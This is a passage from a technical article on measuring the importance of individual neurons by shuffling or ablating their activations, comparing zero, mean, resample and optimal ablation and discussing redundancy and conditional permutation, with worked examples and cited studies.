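| 3 | 25.4 points | Accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7 points |

A high profile concentrated in one class, like that of unit 19, suggests that the network relies on the unit, and mainly for that class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* points out that unit 19 is easy to interpret but no more important overall than other units.

A high and spread profile, like that of unit 12, supports only the first reading. It doesn't show what the unit contributes, because permuting a unit can damage every class whether the unit encodes a feature that many classes share or a split between two groups of classes. The size of the damage doesn't distinguish these cases. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) identified a set of neurons that were highly active in all five programming languages it studied. Disabling them reduced performance to zero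 in every language, and the paper concludes that they encode universal programming constructs. The result would fit equally well if the model needed these neurons to produce any text, and a test on ordinary prose would help to separate the two explanations. The results for single-language sets are clearer. Disabling the Python neurons of one model lowered its Python performance by 82.9%, and the other languages generally suffered little.

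Some profiles fall between these two cases. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons specific to English, Chinese or Vietnamese in the language model LLaMA2-7B and set each group of neurons to zero. Zeroing the "Vietnamese" group lowered accuracy by 14.9 points on a Vietnamese test, 10.6 on an English one and 6.5 on a Chinese one, which gives an index of 0.27. Le and Li describe such groups as language-selective but not exclusive. That seems fair, although "selective" is a little strong for a group whose removal lowers English accuracy by more than 10 points. The index may also understate how concentrated the effect is on Vietnamese. The questions offer four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and Vietnamese accuracy had already fallen to 22.3% and could hardly have fallen further.

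Neurons found using one class are not necessarily specific to it, so naming them after that class can mislead. Zeroing Le and Li's "Chinese" group lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on the Chinese test, but by 2.1 on the English test and 3.8 on the Vietnamese test. The group scored 0.08 on Le and Li's proposed specificity measure, while a random group of the same size scored 0.15.

If the overall score is near zero, the first reading is wrong, at least for the inputs tested. The second may still be right, as the bed unit shows, so an analyst can rule out both only if the whole profile is flat. Even then, the neuron may carry useful information about a class. Amjad and colleagues note that removing single neurons often has a negligible effect because large networks are highly redundant, so they removed many neurons together.

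A negative value in the profile means that the network does better on that class when the neuron is disturbed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that training sacrifices a few digits to get many others right, which would explain unit 3. Small gains can also be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit usually improved accuracy slightly on a few classes, but these classes had no meaningful connection to the unit.

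Negative drops can also push the index out of range. For example, drops of 30, −10 and −10 give an index of 2. Le and Li avoid this in their own measure by counting negative drops as zero, but this hides the gains. It is safer to report the gains separately and calculate an index only from the losses.

### How shuffling can spread the damage

Shuffling also distorts the score, because it moves activations from one class to another. Suppose a network correctly classifies every image from three equally common classes, A, B and C. One neuron has an activation of 1 on every A image and 0 on every other image, and nothing else in its layer identifies A. Whenever this neuron is active, the network predicts A, even if the other neurons provide clear evidence for B or C.

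This neuron serves class A and nothing else, so its index ought to be 1. After a shuffle, however, each image has a one-in-three chance of receiving its activation from an A image. Two thirds of the A images therefore lose the activation they need, and a third of the B and C images receive one that overrides the correct answer. If A images without the activation are divided evenly between B and C, the network's answers look like this:

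| True class | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7 points |
| B | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3 points |
| C | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3 points |

Recall is the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly. The index is (66.7 − 33.3) / (66.7 + 33.3), or 0.33, and the effective number of damaged classes is 2.8 out of 3. Both values suggest that the neuron is fairly general. Setting the neuron to zero instead lowers A's recall by 100 points and doesn't change recall for the other classes, so the index is 1. Zeroing gives the right result here because the neuron's value is normally zero on B and C images.

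Li and Janson use the term "spoofing" for the general mechanism, in which a replacement value can make a model treat one input as if it were another. In a class profile, the resulting drop in performance appears under the wrong classes. Performance falls on the B and C images, although the only information the neuron provided that the network needed about them was that they were not A.

The distortion depends on how common A is. If A makes up a share $p$ of the inputs, a shuffle removes $1-p$ of A's recall and $p$ of every other class's. When $p$ is below one half, the index is $1-2p$. This is 0.8 with ten equally common classes and 0.998 with a thousand, so the problem matters mainly when there are few classes or one class is very common. If A makes up 60% of the inputs, A loses 40 points of recall while B and C lose 60 each, so the profile points to the wrong classes.

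### Restricting the donors

One remedy is to control where the replacement values come from. Requiring a donor input to belong to a different class doesn't work here. Class A then loses 100 points, but half of the donors for B and C are A images, so those classes lose 50 points each and the index is still 0.33.

Leaving A out of the pool of donors altogether does work, because every replacement is then 0, so A loses 100 points and the other classes lose nothing. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance that A is the special class, because they can leave out each class in turn. If they leave out B or C instead, each of the three classes loses 50 points.

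Another approach is to match each input with a similar donor. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the donor is a version of the same problem with a different correct answer, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15. A grammar problem therefore never receives an activation from an arithmetic problem, which removes most of the damage from mixing tasks.

However, matching could make neurons look more specific than they are, because it hides what a task's two versions have in common. If a neuron has the same activation on both versions of a problem, replacing one value with the other changes nothing, however much the network depends on that neuron. For example, a neuron that only marks the input as arithmetic would score zero. Han and colleagues found similar results when they replaced activations with zeros or averages, so this bias is unlikely to explain their main finding.

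Li and Janson raise two further objections to using matched donors, which they call counterfactual ablation. The replacement depends on the original input and may contain useful information about it. Designing suitable pairs for every task also takes human judgement, and general kinds of behaviour may have no natural pairs.

A statistical version of matching shuffles a variable only among examples that are alike in the other variables. *Compensation of feature selection biases accompanied with improved predictive performance* describes this for random forests, where each tree's cut points define which examples count as alike. This method doesn't help with the class-A neuron. Suppose that, apart from this neuron, half of the A images look like B and half look like C. Then one in three of the images that look like B is an A image, as in the full data, so the shuffle reduces performance as much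 as before.

### Counting misses and false alarms separately

Another remedy is to keep the ordinary shuffle but record false alarms as well as recall. For each class, one counts the images of that class that the network now misses and the images of other classes that it now wrongly assigns to that class (false alarms). In the example, misses for A rise by 66.7 percentage points, and false alarms for A rise from zero to 33.3% of the images from other classes. For B, misses rise by 33.3 points and false alarms rise to 16.7%.

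The full table of answers is even more informative. Every new mistake involves A, either as the true class or as the network's answer, which is good evidence that the neuron separates A from everything else. The table would also reveal a neuron that separates groups of classes, such as animals and vehicles, because shuffling that neuron's values would make the network mistake dogs for lorries but not for cats.

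A single importance score per class can mix two kinds of error, missed examples of the class and false alarms. Nilsson and colleagues computed permutation importance separately for the spoken keywords "one", "two" and "three", producing one of the few class-by-class profiles based on actual shuffling. Each keyword had its own classifier, tested on 226 recordings of the keyword and 230 of other digits, so either kind of error could lower a classifier's score. A neuron with a high score for "one" is also not necessarily specific to "one", because it may score just as highly for "two".

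Janitza and colleagues recommend using the area under the curve (AUC), which gives members and non-members of a class equal weight. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher predicted probability for the class than a randomly chosen non-member. In their simulations with 500 examples and only 1% in the smaller class, the usual importance score no longer separated useful variables from noise, but the AUC-based score still did. The AUC-based score also did better than a score computed from the smaller class alone.

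AUC corrects for unequal class sizes, but it doesn't attribute the damage to the right class. If the network in the class-A example always answers with full confidence, the shuffle lowers the AUC by 0.50 for A and by 0.25 for each of B and C, so the index is again 0.33.

### Shuffling within a class

An analyst can also shuffle activations within each class, so that A images swap activations only with other A images. This changes nothing for the class-A neuron, because all the A images have the same activation. The score is therefore zero for every class, even though the network cannot recognise A without the neuron.

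Shuffling a neuron's activations within each class instead tests whether the network uses differences in activation between members of the same class. These differences can matter. When *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* removed unit 20, the network got worse at classifying the digits 1, 6 and 9, but most of the misclassified images within a digit resembled each other, so the unit apparently mattered for a certain way of writing those digits. A within-class shuffle could detect this kind of dependence while excluding the contribution of the classes' average activations.

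### Choosing the largest drop by chance

For every kind of intervention, the index also has the weakness that it uses the class with the largest drop. That drop tends to be an overestimate, for the same reason that the highest score among many neurons does.

Suppose a neuron has no effect on any of ten classes, and each measured drop has independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of the ten drops will average about 1.54 points. Since all ten average zero, the other nine average about −0.17. Putting these averages into the formula gives

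$$\frac{1.54+0.17}{1.54-0.17}\approx 1.25$$

A neuron with no effect thus appears to exceed the supposed maximum of 1. More data wouldn't help, because reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 points would make both averages ten times smaller and leave the index at 1.25. Counting negative drops as zero lowers the index only to about 0.70, which most readers would take for strong specificity.

Errors of a point or more are realistic. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class for places and 50 per class for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so one image changed a class's accuracy by half a point for places and 2 points for ImageNet. If removing a unit changed the result on 4% of images, with gains as likely as losses, the largest drop in any class would be about 4 points for places and about 10 points for ImageNet by chance.

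The clearest effects that Zhou and colleagues report are much larger than chance differences. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the place network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The classes that lost the most accuracy also matched the images that activated the unit, which would not happen if the drops were due to chance. Smaller drops on single ImageNet classes should be interpreted more cautiously.

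The simplest safeguard is to calculate an index only when a neuron's importance reaches a minimum. If the minimum is 3 points and the error is still 1 point, about 1.3% of neurons with no effect will exceed it for at least one of ten classes. In a layer of 4,096 such neurons, that is about 55, so a minimum alone is not enough.

The better safeguard is to split the data, using one half to find the class with the largest drop and the other half to measure the drop for that class and for the rest. For a neuron with no effect, the chosen class then has an average drop of zero in the second half, the same as every other class. Li and Subramani used separate data in this way, selecting components on 1,000 examples per task and measuring the damage on 200 others. Han and colleagues' comparison is similarly protected because they selected neurons on one task and measured the damage on different ones.

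Splitting the data in half makes the errors in each measurement about 1.4 times as large. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision. Swapping also shows whether both halves give the same class. For a neuron with no effect, this would happen only about one time in ten.

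## How does shuffling a neuron differ from switching it off?

Most of the importance profiles above come from experiments that set units to zero instead of shuffling them, and the class-A neuron showed that the two operations can disagree about the same neuron. Both are forms of ablation. They differ only in the value that replaces the neuron's activation:

- Zero ablation uses 0 on every input.
- Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs.
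- Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another, randomly drawn input.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed, uses the one constant that does the least harm on average.

All four replacements are statistically independent of the current input. Adding random noise to the activation is weaker because part of the original value remains.

Shuffling is resample ablation over a fixed data set. For any given input, each of the $n$ stored activations is equally likely to be the replacement, so the expected score is the same as if the analyst drew each input's replacement independently from the stored values. The only difference is that a shuffle uses each stored value exactly once, while independent draws can repeat some values and omit others.

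*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that fixing a neuron at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer, which are the fixed numbers that layer's neurons add to their weighted sums. This is useful for pruning because the result is an ordinary, smaller network. A shuffled neuron can't be removed this way because its replacement value varies from input to input.

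### What each method adds to the score

The differences are easiest to see when the readout is linear. Suppose the output is $wh$ plus terms that don't involve the neuron, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ is the neuron's outgoing weight. Replacing $h$ with $h'$ changes the output by $w(h'-h)$. If $h'$ is independent of $h$, the mean squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^2(h'-h)^2\big]=w^2\Big[\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(h')+\big(\mathbb{E}[h']-\mathbb{E}[h]\big)^2\Big]$$

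The first term comes from losing the neuron's variation, which is the only part of its activity that distinguishes one input from another. The second comes from noise added by the replacement, and the third from a shift in the neuron's average.

Mean ablation adds no noise and no shift, so only the first term remains. Shuffling also adds no shift, but the replacement varies as much as the original, so the score is twice that of mean ablation. Zero ablation adds no noise but shifts the average by $\mathbb{E}[h]$, which gives a score of $w^2\mathbb{E}[h^2]$. The table gives the scores for two hypothetical neurons with $w=2$, each of which takes its two values equally often.

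| Replacement | Mean squared change | $h$ is 0 or 1 | $h$ is 10 or 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled value | $2w^2\mathrm{Var}(h)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | $w^2\mathrm{Var}(h)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | $w^2\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ | 2 | 442 |

The two neurons carry the same information. Adding 10 to the first neuron's activation turns it into the second, and subtracting 20 from the output's bias keeps the network's outputs exactly the same. Zero ablation nevertheless gives the second neuron a score 221 times as high as the first, because it also counts the constant offset.

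Shuffling and mean ablation always rank neurons in the same order here, since one score is twice the other. Zero ablation can produce a different order whenever neurons have different averages. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads, where zeroing removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper still uses zero ablation, as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is completely off.

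Whether an offset counts as information depends on the inputs, though. Suppose the second neuron is at 10 or 11 on arithmetic problems and at 0 on all other text. If the test set contains only arithmetic, shuffling gives a score of 2. If half of it is other text, the variance rises from 0.25 to about 27.7 and the score rises to 221.5. The network is unchanged, but the offset now separates arithmetic from other text in the readout.

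Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across a data set and preserve what is constant, so a researcher can study a narrow task without also disrupting general grammar processing. But because shuffling also preserves what is constant, a low score from shuffling on arithmetic problems is not evidence that the network could do arithmetic with the neuron switched off.

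### Deletion and spoofing

The noise term in the linear formula is unrelated to the information that the neuron supplied. Li and Janson extend this point to networks of any kind by dividing the harm from ablation into deletion, the loss of true information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing spread the class-A neuron's damage to the other classes. The false information can make one input look like another, and it can also contradict what the other neurons indicate, so that later layers receive activations unlike those they received in training.

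The difference shows in an example with two inputs from different classes and a network where one component alone decides the answer. If the network no longer had the component's information and handled its absence sensibly, it would give each class a probability of 50%, and the loss would be about 0.69. If the component instead took its value from the other input, the network would give the wrong class a probability of 100%, and the loss would be infinite.

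In a less extreme case, suppose the two classes are equally common and the intact network assigns the correct class a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01. After a shuffle, half of the inputs receive a value from their own class and keep that loss. The other half receive a value from the other class, and the probability of the correct class drops to 1%, for a loss of 4.61. The average loss is 2.31, compared with 0.69 for a constant that leaves the network undecided, so spoofing accounts for about 70% of the increase. Accuracy is 50% with either method, because the shuffled network is right on half of the inputs and an undecided network guesses correctly half the time. The choice of replacement can therefore matter much more for loss than for accuracy.

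Li and Janson also prove that no replacement independent of the input can do less harm, on average, than the best constant. Let $g(a)$ be the network's expected loss when the neuron is fixed at $a$. If the replacement is a random value $A$, independent of the input, its expected loss is an average of $g$ over the values that $A$ can take, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value of $g$:

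$$\mathbb{E}[g(A)]\ \ge\ \min_a g(a)$$

The result holds for the average over all shuffles, but a single shuffle can do less harm by chance. In the six-input example, one shuffle in twenty changed nothing.

Shuffling a neuron and fixing it at the best constant both remove all of its information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any difference between the two scores entirely to spoofing. With a linear readout and squared loss, the best constant is the mean, and spoofing is exactly half of the shuffling score. In other cases the analyst has to search for the constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, but for a single neuron, trying a few dozen values across its range should be enough.

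Optimal ablation may not remove spoofing completely, because every value of a neuron might strongly indicate some particular kind of input, leaving no neutral value. Li and Janson also acknowledge that an optimised replacement could activate mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task, although they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.

### How large is the difference in a real network?

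Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They ablated 156 components one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The components were attention heads and MLP blocks (whole layers of neurons), not single neurons.

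| Ablation | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Average effect | Rank correlation with matched donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Li and Janson interpret more than 80% of the resample effect for the median component as spoofing. The share for mean ablation also shows how far these components are from the linear case, where the mean would be the best constant and the share would be 100%.

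The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with that of counterfactual ablation, whose donors are versions of the same sentence with different names. Resample and mean ablation agreed with it about equally well, and zero ablation agreed much less. An analyst who only wants to rank components therefore loses little by resampling, if counterfactual ablation is a good standard, which is open to the objections mentioned earlier.

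The gap is probably smaller for a single neuron, which has only one number for optimal ablation to adjust at each position in the sentence, while a head or a block has many. The task also made resampling unusually disruptive because its sentences follow several templates, so the activation for a name in one sentence might replace the activation for a verb in another. Li and Janson report that the resample loss was relatively low on a second task, in which all sentences share one template.

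Zero can be a better choice if the network was trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. The network then learns that a zero can mean missing information. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation measures deletion accurately in this case, but they expect such a network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each one look less important.

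### Using the most common value

A neuron's average may be a value it never takes. Suppose a neuron is at 0 on 90% of inputs and at 10 on the rest, and the readout depends only on whether the activation is above 0.5. The average is 1, which is above the threshold, so mean ablation makes the readout wrong on 90% of inputs. Zero ablation makes it wrong on 10%, and shuffling on 18%. Mean ablation therefore does the most damage of the three here, although it does the least in the linear case.

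Experiments disagree about whether fixing a neuron at zero or at its mean does less damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) fixed units at zero in all its ablation experiments. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* could not generally reproduce an earlier finding that mean ablation does more damage than zero ablation. The result depended on the activation function, the regularisation used in training and the order in which the neurons were removed.

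*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* proposes "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common value. To find this value, the analyst sorts the neuron's activations into narrow bins and takes the midpoint of the fullest bin, which would be close to 0 in the example above. The method is based on the hypothesis that each neuron has a default activation and departs from it when the input contains a feature the neuron responds to. If so, setting the neuron to a value other than its default would add noise as well as remove information.

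The paper tested the method by ablating randomly chosen neurons inside the attention heads of four models. With half of these neurons ablated, three of the models had the following accuracy, in percent:

| Replacement | Mistral 7B (text) | RoBERTa Large (text) | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
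| Resampled | 17.9 to 27.0 | 16.1 to 24.8 | 39.3 |

Setting neurons to zero, to their mean activation or to the peak of their activation distribution gave similar results. Most of the neurons had activations spread roughly symmetrically around zero, so these three values were close together. In the image model, the choice of neurons mattered far more than the choice of constant.

Resampling did much worse, but this overstates the damage an ordinary shuffle would do. The donor inputs for the text models were random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which are as artificial as the random pixels given to the image model. In the linear formula, such donors can shift a neuron's average as well as add noise, while a shuffle leaves the average unchanged. Resampling was not always worse, either. With 90% of the neurons ablated in RoBERTa, activations from random tokens gave the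 lowest loss of any method, at 11.3 compared with 13.0 for zero ablation.

### Swapping compared with zeroing in 2026

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, ran both operations on the same components of GPT-2 small and the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer at the final position, once with zeros and once with that layer's output on a similar prompt. They measured the mean squared change in the difference between the correct answer's logit and a wrong answer's logit.

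In GPT-2 small, swapping the output of the first MLP layer did 2.31 times as much damage as zeroing it on a fact-recall task. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the layer's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first place to 95th. Three standard importance methods, including zero ablation, ranked this layer between 9th and 13th of the model's 24 layers, while swapping ranked it first. On the indirect-object task, zeroing did more damage than swapping.

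Guo and colleagues conclude that if swapping hurts more than zeroing, the layer transports content, and if zeroing hurts more, the rest of the computation needs the layer to be present. In the linear formula with random donors, the shuffling score minus the zero-ablation score is $w^2(\mathrm{Var}(h)-\mathbb{E}[h]^2)$, which is positive whenever the standard deviation is larger than the mean in magnitude. A simpler possibility is therefore that the sign changes between tasks just because the layer's average output is larger in magnitude on one of them.

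Guo and colleagues checked their result by replacing zero ablation with mean ablation, and the difference stayed positive. This is weak support, because in the linear case with random donors that difference is positive for every component that varies. But their figures show that the linear formula is incomplete, since zeroing the layer did less damage than setting it to its mean, which cannot happen with a linear readout whose weights are fixed.

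Their strongest evidence that swapping finds something useful comes from a pruning test. They kept only the two layers their method ranked highest for factual recall and set the other 22 to zero. The model still answered 70.0% of the prompts correctly, compared with 57.4% when they chose the two layers by zero ablation.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the data. The average outputs of these heads apparently contributed little. Li and Subramani, who call zero an arbitrary value, also repeated their main experiments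 with mean ablation.

The choice of ablation matters more when researchers evaluate a whole circuit or a method for finding one. Miller and colleagues found that the scores of known circuits depended heavily on how the other components were ablated. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), several gradient-based methods were good at finding the components that matter under swapping but did much worse under zero ablation.

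None of these experiments shuffled a single neuron over a test set. A neuron that contributes little to the next layer probably behaves more like the linear case than an entire layer does, because most readouts change roughly linearly when the change to their input is small enough.

### Realistic values in unrealistic combinations

The main argument for shuffling is that it replaces each activation with a value the neuron took on some input, whereas an average may be a value the neuron never takes. The analyst doesn't have to assume that zero means "off" or optimise a replacement value, and an offset that is constant across the data has no effect on the score.

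The main argument against shuffling is that, as noted earlier, a realistic value for one neuron may be impossible alongside the activations of the others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple case. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input is at (1, 0) and another is at (0, 1). Giving the second input the first neuron's value from the first input moves it to (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Setting the first neuron to zero would always leave the point inside this circle. The paper extends the proof to every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where the range of each neuron doesn't depend on the others. For any other shape, enough swaps will produce a combination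 that never occurs naturally.

Li and Janson argue that this objection applies to nearly every intervention on a neuron. The neurons in a layer are so closely related that changing one, even to its mean, usually creates a combination of activations that the network never produces. They think it matters more whether later layers respond differently to the new value. If the next layer depends only on whether an activation is positive, replacing 3 with 5 has no effect on it, even if the resulting combination is unnatural. A natural combination can still make the network respond as if it had received a different input.

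Grant and colleagues similarly distinguish between harmless departures from natural activations, which don't affect later computation, and "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that the network does not normally use. A pernicious departure could make a neuron look important for a reason that never applies on real inputs, and it is difficult to tell the two kinds apart.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure that these stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then replaced activations in various ways and switched the hidden pathways off to see which replacements had produced the expected answer only because of them. Measuring how far the replaced activations were from natural ones did not help identify these replacements. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the usual distance measures had an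 AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Their own method restricts neurons in later layers to the ranges they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. It worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges (AUC 0.82 to 1.00). When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version, which first moved the activations towards patterns from similar ordinary prompts, did better in most of these cases but was unreliable in some.

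That harder case resembles what a shuffle does in its own layer, where each value is normal but the combination may be abnormal. Nobody knows how often this misleads analysts in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful replacements relied on neurons outside their usual ranges, but that check cannot reliably detect abnormal combinations of normal values. Shuffling only among similar inputs, as described earlier, would avoid many such combinations, but it would also change what the score measures.

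## What happens when neurons overlap or work together?

Neurons in the same layer rarely carry separate pieces of information. Several may carry the same information, and some information may be present only in a combination of neurons. In both cases, the score of a single neuron can be a poor measure of how much the network depends on it.

### Two copies of the same neuron

Consider again a neuron that is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, with an outgoing weight of 2 in a linear readout. Its permutation importance, measured as the mean squared change in output, is 2. Now replace it with two identical copies, each with a weight of 1. The output stays the same on every input, but the scores change:

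| Shuffled neurons | Mean squared change |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.5 |
| Both copies, each in its own order | 1.5 |
| Both copies, in the same order | 2 |

If a neuron that scores 2 is split into two identical copies with half its weight each, each copy scores only 0.5, because the score squares the change in output. The separate scores add up to 1, half of the pair's joint score. With ten copies, each would score 0.02 and the sum would be 0.2. Shuffling all the copies at once, but in separate orders, also underestimates the group's score, because the random replacement values partly cancel.

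A low score can therefore mean that a neuron is either unused or replaceable. In a classifier, a replaceable neuron can even score exactly zero. Suppose three identical neurons are active on only one of two equally common classes, and the readout follows the majority of the three. Shuffling one neuron's activations across examples never changes the answer, but shuffling two neurons' activations in the same order lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

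A second copy of a neuron doesn't always protect accuracy when the first is shuffled. If the readout answers "dog" whenever at least one of the two copies is active, setting one to zero doesn't lower accuracy, because the other still signals every dog. Shuffling one lowers accuracy to 75%, because half of the images without a dog now receive a false "dog" signal, which the other copy can't cancel.

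The scores also depend on how the readout divides its weight between identical neurons. If it gives two copies weights of 2 and 0, they score 2 and 0. Amjad and colleagues use identical neurons to show a weakness of mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class. Both copies of an informative neuron get a high value, even though either could replace the other if the outgoing weights were adjusted.

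### Neurons that are informative only in combination

Amjad and colleagues also give the opposite example, based on the logical operation exclusive-or. Two neurons are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the class is 1 if exactly one of the neurons is active. Knowing the value of one neuron leaves both classes equally likely, so each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class, but the two values together determine it.

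Permutation importance detects both neurons. Shuffling either one flips its value on half of the inputs, and each flip turns a right answer into a wrong one, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, describe this sensitivity to interactions as a key advantage of the importance scores from random forests. It matters in genetics, for instance, where a marker may be relevant only in combination with others.

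Shuffling both exclusive-or neurons also causes a 50-point drop, so their separate scores add up to twice the joint score, whereas the copies' separate scores added up to half of it. This comparison might serve as a test, where a sum below the joint score indicates redundancy and a sum above it indicates cooperation. The test for redundancy works fairly well. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment by Meyes and colleagues in which removing a pair of neurons often did more damage than the two single removals added together, which suggests redundancy.

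Separate scores can also add up to more than the joint score when neurons oppose each other without cooperating. If the two copies have weights of 2 and −1, the second cancels part of the first. Their separate scores are 2 and 0.5, which add up to five times the joint score. Shuffling both in the same order gives only 0.5, because together they contribute the same as a single copy with a weight of 1.

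### Testing a network where it has no data

Overlap between neurons can also make a score too high. If two neurons $a$ and $b$ have the same activation on every input, the readouts $a+b$ and $a+b+10(a-b)^2$ always give the same output, because $a-b$ is zero. Shuffling $a$ makes the neurons differ on half of the inputs, and the score is 0.5 with the first readout and 50.5 with the second. The second score is higher only because shuffling creates combinations of activations that never occur on real inputs.

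*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) raises this objection for input variables. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling one of them creates records of pregnant men, and the score then depends on predictions for people the model never saw in training. These predictions are extrapolations, and different learning methods extrapolate differently.

Permutation scores can overrate correlated variables. In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. The first five variables had equal weights, so they should have been equally important. When all the variables were independent, the permutation scores from random forests and small neural networks ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the scores from both kinds of model ranked those two above the other three, and frequently above a variable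 whose weight was 20% larger.

Linear models were unaffected. Hooker and Mentch prove that a linear model's expected score depends only on the variable's own weight and variance, as in the earlier formulas. Permutation scores are misleading when a flexible model has correlated inputs. A network's neurons are nearly always correlated, and the readout is usually flexible. The exception is the last hidden layer, where each logit is often a weighted sum of the activations, so a score based on squared changes in a logit has no extrapolation error.

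The objection applies somewhat differently to neurons. In the simulation, the equation that generated the data determined the correct ranking, and the fitted model could produce a wrong one. A neuron has no true importance apart from its network, so a strong reaction to an unnatural combination is a real property of the network. But like the pernicious departures described earlier, that reaction doesn't show what the network needs on real inputs.

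### Shuffling only what the other neurons cannot predict

The usual way to handle overlap is conditional permutation, which changes a variable only in ways consistent with the values of the other variables. In an example from Strobl and colleagues, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but this association disappears among patients who are similarly ill. Once the severity of illness is known, the complication rate adds little or nothing to a prediction of mortality, yet it can still have a high ordinary importance score.

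Their own method, the shuffle among similar examples described earlier, was specific to random forests. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, describe one that works with any model, including a neural network. Applied to a hidden neuron, it has five steps:

1. Fit a second model that predicts the neuron's activation from the activations of the other neurons in the layer.
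2. Subtract the prediction from the real activation on each input. The remainder is the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across inputs.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for the input that received it, and use the sum as the new activation.
5. Run the readout, record the change in loss, and average over repeated shuffles.

In symbols, the new activation on input $i$ is

$$\tilde a_{ij}=\hat a_{ij}+\big(a_{\pi(i)j}-\hat a_{\pi(i)j}\big)$$

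where $\hat a_{ij}$ is the prediction and $\pi(i)$ is the donor input.

Chamma and colleagues used this method on input variables to avoid false findings. They show that in a linear model, a variable with no real effect can keep a nonzero ordinary score if it is correlated with the others, however large the test set. This happens because its fitted weight is slightly wrong and the errors in the other weights don't cancel out. The variable's conditional score goes to zero as the training and test sets grow. For a neuron, however, the network uses the weight even if it is wrong, so the ordinary score would not be a false finding about the network.

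Unlike the ordinary score, the conditional score measures only what a neuron contributes to the readout that the other neurons do not. For a linear readout, it is $2w^2$ times the variance that remains once the other activations are known. If a neuron with an ordinary score of 2 has a linear correlation of 0.9 with the best prediction from the others, 19% of its variance remains and its conditional score is 0.38. Two identical copies each score 0. The exclusive-or neurons are independent of each other, so they still score the full 50 points.

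Hooker and Mentch show that for linear models, the conditional score is about twice the increase in loss from refitting the model without the variable. Conditional permutation therefore measures something close to how much a refitted model would suffer without the variable, which Fisher and colleagues wanted to keep separate from how much the existing model relies on it. This is useful to someone who plans to prune a network and retrain it, but less useful to an auditor. If two identical neurons encode a person's sex and the network uses both, both conditional scores are zero and the auditor would miss them.

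Neither question is always the right one. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases*, a letter about random forests, describes the ordinary score's behaviour under correlation as "not outright wrong", because there are several concepts of importance. In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) treat the choice as a matter of degree, with a threshold in the algorithm that moves the score towards one concept or the other.

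### Why conditioning is difficult inside a network

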